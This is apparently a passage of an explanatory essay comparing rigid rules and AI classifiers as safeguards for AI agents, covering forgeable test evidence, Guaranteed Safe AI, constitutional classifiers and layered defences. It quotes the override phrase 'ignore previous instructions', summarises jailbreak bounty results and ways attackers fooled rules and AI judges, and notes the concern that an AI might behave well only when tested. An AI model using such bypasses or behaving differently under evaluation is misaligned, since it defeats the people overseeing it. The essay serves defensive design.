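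The NCSC's David C is wary of some rigid safeguards, though, such as filters that block known bad phrases like "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Such a filter is as deterministic as a spending cap, but nobody can list every sentence that might mislead an agent the way a designer can list its tools. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) likewise calls for deterministic enforcement only for critical, high-stakes actions, and for that enforcement to operate independently of the agent.

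### Who can write the evidence

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) directly compares fixed rules with AI judges. It examines a tool that looks for security weaknesses and has to decide whether each of its test attacks worked. An attacker could make nine of the tool's 15 fixed rules confirm a weakness that wasn't there, because those rules relied on material the attacker could write. The other six relied on evidence outside the attacker's control, such as a secret the tester had just generated.

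The attacker could also fool the AI judges, which read attacker-written material too, though this generally took more text than fooling a rule. So the source of the evidence mattered, not whether the check was deterministic. The judges were fairly small open models, and the result might differ for stronger ones, but that wouldn't change the finding about the rules.

An agent's safeguards should depend on information that an attacker can't fake. A spending cap checks the payment amount, which a thief can't disguise, but a thief can get past a rule that lets through any invoice marked "approved" by typing that word. Anthropic applied this principle to a probabilistic safeguard when it withheld the contents of web pages from auto mode's classifier.

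### Proofs about the world

CaMeL controls which commands an agent issues. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using three components to guarantee that an AI's effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would lead to, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the actions meet the specification according to the model. For an AI system that runs a furnace, the model would relate fuel settings to temperature, the specification would set a maximum temperature, and the verifier would approve only settings that provably keep the temperature below that maximum.

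The safety guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe can be either a proof that the system never breaks the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. They do object to relying on tests alone. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. They also worry that an AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

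In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes the world models that formal proofs about AI would rely on. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a machine will not make dangerous DNA, one proposed use of formal verification, would require a model that would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" to build. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

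Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, it could imply only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. She adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a more cautious backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

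The reply about monitoring goes too far, because every guarantee rests on assumptions and a monitor can reveal when one of them has failed. But under Ammann's defence, the less designers know, the more possibilities their model must allow for, and the more harmless actions the verifier will reject along with the harmful ones. That may be tolerable for a furnace, but another critic asked how anyone would build such a cautious model of human psychology. If it means the AI can hardly talk to people, few companies will accept it.

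The British research agency ARIA funds work on this approach through a £59 million programme that Ammann now directs, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's original aims were to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple, then the director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency had called off a competition to fund specialised AI for the purpose because general models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

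The programme has since narrowed its initial focus to cybersecurity. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for producing formal proofs with AI, and ARIA has dropped a planned round of funding for computer-controlled physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

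Software is a sensible place to start, because a formal description can match a program far more closely than any model can match a human body. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it doesn't show that the larger ambition was impossible. But there is still no known guaranteed gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI system. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, which is where the function that subtracted one from a number went wrong.

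### Harm that no rule describes

An AI company may want its model to help chemistry students but not people making chemical weapons. A list of forbidden words would block many of the students, while anyone determined could avoid the words. Anthropic uses "constitutional classifiers". Its staff write a "constitution" describing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a language model generates examples of each, and the classifiers learn from them.

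In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first version against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. One apparent success exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier's stop signal.

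The 3,000-hour figure comes from that early version, which refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. In automated tests, the model it protected refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. With this newer version, refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

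Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. In their final design, a detector that takes very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only triggers a second check. The table compares this design with earlier ones, including Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design. In the table, a "serious hole" means a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

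| Design | Added computing, old design = 100 | Serious holes found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal detector, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Computation fell sharply, and a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, some of them presumably justified. The improvement in security is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious holes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Paid volunteers may also miss what specialists would find. Experts working outside the reward scheme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though they needed substantial effort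 and automated tools.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Still, the only real rigid alternative is refusing to discuss chemistry, so the reasonable comparison is with having no classifier. A classifier with holes prevents a good deal more harm than none if each hole takes around 30 hours to find and Anthropic then closes it.

One classifier's miss rate doesn't show how likely the whole system is to cause harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes estimating that likelihood with methods like those nuclear engineers use. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each cause could lead to harm, estimate the probabilities along the way, and record their reasoning and doubts in a workbook. Nuclear engineers learned from WASH-1400 that a ranking of dangers can be useful even when the total risk is very uncertain. The same is probably true of AI,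 where systems change so fast that data on failures soon go out of date.

### Two layers and the gap they share

The security paper by Google's Díaz, Kern and Olive, the source of the $500 spending rule example, describes a system that combines both kinds of safeguard. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), the first layer is a deterministic policy engine outside the AI model that checks each action the agent requests. The second layer includes training against attacks, classifiers, and models that examine the agent's plans. A person must confirm critical or irreversible actions. The first layer still works if an attacker has manipulated the model, and the second can handle cases that depend on context, such as whether emailing a summary is theft.

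How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attempts as the first. Suppose a rule stops 600 of 1,000 dangerous attempts, and a classifier on its own would miss 100 of the 1,000. If those 100 misses are spread evenly, 40 of the 400 attempts that get past the rule will also get past the classifier, but the number could be higher or lower if they are not.

| Where the classifier's 100 misses fall | Among the 600 the rule stops | Among the other 400 | Attempts that pass both |
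|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| All where the rule is silent | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All where the rule applies | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the classifier misses 25% of the attempts the rule doesn't block, and 100 get through, the same number as with no rule. This case is extreme, but something like it could easily happen, because people write rules for dangers they can recognise and describe, and those are often easy for a classifier to catch too. In the Claude Code study, people were similarly worse at catching the commands that the classifier had missed.

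An attacker who knows the rule can do more harm by limiting all 1,000 attempts to actions it doesn't cover. The classifier then lets through 100 if it misses 10% of such attempts, and 250 if it misses 25%. The rule may still be worth having if it covers the most harmful actions completely. The two-channel calculation for reactors depends on the same condition to give a useful result.

A team can find out whether the classifier misses 10% or 25% of the attempts that the rule lets through by running it on a sample of them. In a sample of 100, a 10% miss rate would usually produce between 4 and 16 misses, and a 25% miss rate between 17 and 33. Testing the rule and the classifier separately would not reveal the difference.

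The team can also choose layers that are likely to fail differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that two outside classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than an outside classifier's scores did with those of their internal detector. They also found that combining the two different kinds worked best. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that one defence can weaken another, so engineers have to design the layers together. For instance, staff who trust the classifier may write looser rules.

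### Choosing between them

An engineer can choose between a rigid and a probabilistic safeguard in most cases by asking whether a rule can cover the harm, whether the harm is reversible, whether an attacker can keep trying, and how much useful work the safeguard would block.

Nobody can write a rule that picks out exactly the emails that steal data, but a rule against all email to unapproved addresses covers every such theft by email. Removing outward communication, CaMeL's fixed plans and Ammann's cautious world models also forbid more than the harm itself, because the broader category is easier to define. The engineer has to decide whether preventing the harm is worth losing the useful work in that category.

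Suppose an agent sends 400 useful messages a month to unapproved addresses, each worth $5. Banning such messages costs $2,000 a month. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them costs $10, but it misses 1% of attempted thefts. If attackers make 10 independent attempts a month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%, so the ban is the better choice if a theft would cost more than about $21,000. If they make 100 attempts, the chance is 63%, and the threshold falls to about $3,100. A rigid safeguard is therefore worthwhile for much smaller harms when attackers can keep trying.

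Harm is worse when no one can undo it. Published data can't be recalled, for example, but a wrongly edited file in a project that keeps every earlier version takes a minute to restore, so a classifier, or no safeguard at all, may be enough for such edits.

| Action | Can a rule cover the harm? | Can someone undo it? | Can an attacker keep trying? | Useful work a rule would block | Reasonable choice |
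|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making large payments | Yes | Seldom | Yes | Little, if the user can approve exceptions | A spending cap outside the model |
| Emailing new addresses | Yes, by blocking them all | No | Yes | Varies | A ban if the data are valuable, otherwise a classifier |
| Editing files with saved versions | Hardly | Yes | Sometimes | A great deal | A classifier |
| Answering chemistry questions | No | No | Yes, unless the company closes accounts | A great deal | A classifier, with action against repeated attempts |
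| Deleting old experiment files | Not if ownership is unclear | Only with a backup | Rarely | A fair amount | A backup first, then a classifier |

Even the easy cases need care. A cap on each payment still lets a thief make a hundred $90 purchases, so the daily total should be capped too.

The last row is harder because the harm is permanent and depends on what the user meant. An automatic backup makes the deletion reversible, so the classifier's occasional mistakes don't destroy anyone's work. Delaying outgoing emails helps in a similar way if someone reviews the flagged ones in time. Limits on attempts and clearer instructions from the user also help. These changes are often easier than improving the classifier, and they don't require anyone to write a rule for a harm that nobody can define.
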